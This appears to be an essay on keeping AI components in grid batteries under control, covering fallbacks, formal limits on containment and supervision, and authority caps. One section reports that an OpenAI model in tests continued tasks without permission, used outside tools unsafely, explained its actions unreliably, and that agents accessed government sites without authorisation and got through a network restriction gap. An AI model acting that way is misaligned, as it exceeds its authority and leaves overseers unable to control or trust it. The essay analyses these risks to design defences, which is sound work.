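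Running different models at different stations would keep a fault in one model manageable only if the company had at least five. With two models, a fault in one takes out ten stations, and the other ten can carry the load of only 2.5 of those. The remaining stations can cover for four at most, so no model could run at more than four. Each of the five models would need its own tests and updates, and if they were trained on the same weather records, they might still fail on the same day. A fallback that shares neither data nor software with the model is cheaper and probably better, provided that it can carry the load. Releasing updates in stages protects against a bad new version but not against an old flaw that only certain weather triggers.

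### Agents that exceed their scope

The battery model can be wrong, but its output is always a number that the power electronics use as a charging rate. A language-model agent instead receives a goal in words, plans its own steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line. With 30 available commands, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten. Engineers can forbid individual commands, but they cannot review every sequence to decide which ones the user would have approved.

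On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done, and a supervisor may have little other evidence of its actions.

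The model had improved in another respect, since it gave up less often when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within its authority. An agent that treats an access refusal as one more obstacle to work around persists, but it also exceeds its authority.

OpenAI had already seen similar behaviour outside these tests. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. According to CBS News, the information on those sites was public. In another case, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, so the controls outside the model were faulty too.

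OpenAI later released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in October. The company says this model is more likely to stay within scope than GPT-5.6 Terra, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), but the comparison is not evidence about Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access.

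These events have little bearing on a frozen load forecast or a channel predictor. Neither has tools, so neither can contact a website when a task becomes difficult. The evidence all comes from OpenAI's own account of general-purpose agents, so it gives grid companies no failure rate they could use. The events become relevant once someone connects an agent to the narrow component. For example, a supplier might sell a maintenance assistant that reads fault reports and can also adjust battery settings. The assistant could then send commands to the battery, even though the battery's own model had not changed.

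A grid company should therefore define the agent's scope through its access rights instead of its written instructions. The agent could be allowed to read reports and to call one function that proposes a setting, which then goes through the usual limits. It should hold no passwords for anything else. If the function accepts only a number between −2 and 2, even an inventive agent can do little to the battery, although it could still mislead the person who reads its reports. The operator has to test the restriction by trying to get around it, as OpenAI's network gap shows.

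### What computability theory rules out

Some researchers argue that control of advanced AI is impossible in principle. They start from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "never outputs a number above 2". Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length, or whether the program finishes a given input within 1,000 steps, which anyone can check by running it.

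Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply similar reasoning to harm. Their proof has four steps:

1. Assume that a perfect checker exists, which can tell for any program and any input whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take an arbitrary program T, isolated from the world so that it cannot do harm itself. Build a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful.
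3. The new program does harm only if T finishes. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore also reveals whether T ever finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program. The perfect checker therefore cannot exist.

The researchers extend this to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine could run any program and take harmful actions. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case, and that some rate of error will always remain.

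The *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. CSER argues that the proof rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but engineers need to know only about the program they are installing. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that designers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but consider it unusable for a superintelligence. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further than CSER and disputes that Rice's theorem can in general settle whether it is possible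 to decide if a machine has a given trait.

If the last line of the battery's control program limits every command to between −2 and 2 megawatts, a short proof shows that no command exceeds 2 megawatts, whatever the model does. The proof still holds if the supplier replaces the model, but it does not establish that 2 megawatts is always safe.

Proving something about the model itself is harder because of the number of possible inputs. A frozen model that takes three 16-bit sensor readings has 2^48, or about 280 trillion, possible inputs. A computer that tests a million a second would finish in about nine years, and a thousand computers would need a little over three days. With ten readings, the number of inputs has 49 digits, which is too many for any computer to test. Engineers then need mathematical methods that avoid testing every input, but so far these do not scale to large networks.

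The theorem rules out only a perfect checker, which must be right about every harmless program as well as every harmful one. A checker that may also answer "don't know" is still possible, and the system can block whatever the checker cannot prove safe. Safety filters do roughly this, and they block some harmless actions as a result. An agent that writes and runs its own code comes closer to meeting the assumptions of the 2021 paper, and a cautious checker might block most of what it writes. For such an agent, it is easier to restrict what the code can reach than to check the code itself.

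### A supervisor with few responses

Another formal limit concerns the supervisor. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In its simplest form, it assumes that two different disturbances never lead to the same outcome if the response is the same. Then

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

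Suppose 12 kinds of fault can affect the battery and the supervisor has three responses: leave the model running, switch to the timetable or disconnect the battery. At least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes are possible however well she chooses. Each response produces the outcome she wants for at most one kind of fault, so she can succeed with at most three of the 12. More training would not help, because she lacks suitable actions.

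This assumption is usually too pessimistic for real equipment. Switching to the timetable gives the same acceptable result after a crash, a bad update or a corrupted weather feed, so one button can deal with many faults. This is why a good safe state is valuable. But when the load reaches 95% and the timetable supports only 80%, pressing the button causes a power cut whatever the fault was. Dependence can thus leave the supervisor without an effective response even though every control is still on her screen.

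Operators can also reduce the variety of situations that reach the human supervisor. For example, a fixed range with a maximum of 2 megawatts reduces commands of 5, 20 and 500 megawatts to 2 megawatts. The law of requisite variety explains why supervising an unrestricted agent with a stop button is unpromising, since the agent can create many more kinds of situation than one button can correct.

### Can operators keep the caps in place?

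The case for continued control depends on the operator capping a component's authority (what it can change), the number of sites that use it, and the load that depends on it. For the 20 stations, no command could exceed 2 megawatts, no more than four stations could run the same version unless each had an independent fallback, and no load could depend on the model unless the fallback could carry it. Engineers could then work out the worst result of a total model failure without understanding the model. A more capable model would not change the calculation as long as it could not get around the caps. Stewart and colleagues similarly recommend keeping fallback and manual operation for actions with serious consequences, such as automatic grid protection, and allowing more automation for customer energy reports.

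The objection to caps is that they cost money every day. In the dependence example, a company that loads its network to 95% serves about 19% more demand with the same equipment than one that stops at 80%, so it can charge less. Stewart and colleagues describe suppliers racing to add AI to their products, and small utilities adopting it despite the risks because they fear missing savings. They also expect regulation to lag behind. Google's cooling team likewise planned to widen the narrow range within which its system first operated.

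The evidence that competition erodes voluntary caps is mixed. OpenAI gave up a planned release in a very competitive market, although it had a successor on sale within two months. Between 2025 and 2026, data centre operators became slightly less willing to let AI control equipment. Many grid companies have regional monopolies, whereas mobile operators compete directly for customers. Competition probably erodes voluntary caps fastest where customers can switch easily and failures are rare.

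A cap that binds every company is more durable. Grid operators in Europe and North America must already plan for the sudden loss of any single major element, such as a large power station or line, even though the reserve this requires costs money and usually stands idle. Regulators could treat all the stations that run one model version as a single element. The company at 95% would then need 15 points of reserve, which would remove much of the profit from outgrowing its fallback. To enforce this, regulators would have to know which version each station runs, and an operator that bought its batteries with the model built in may not know.
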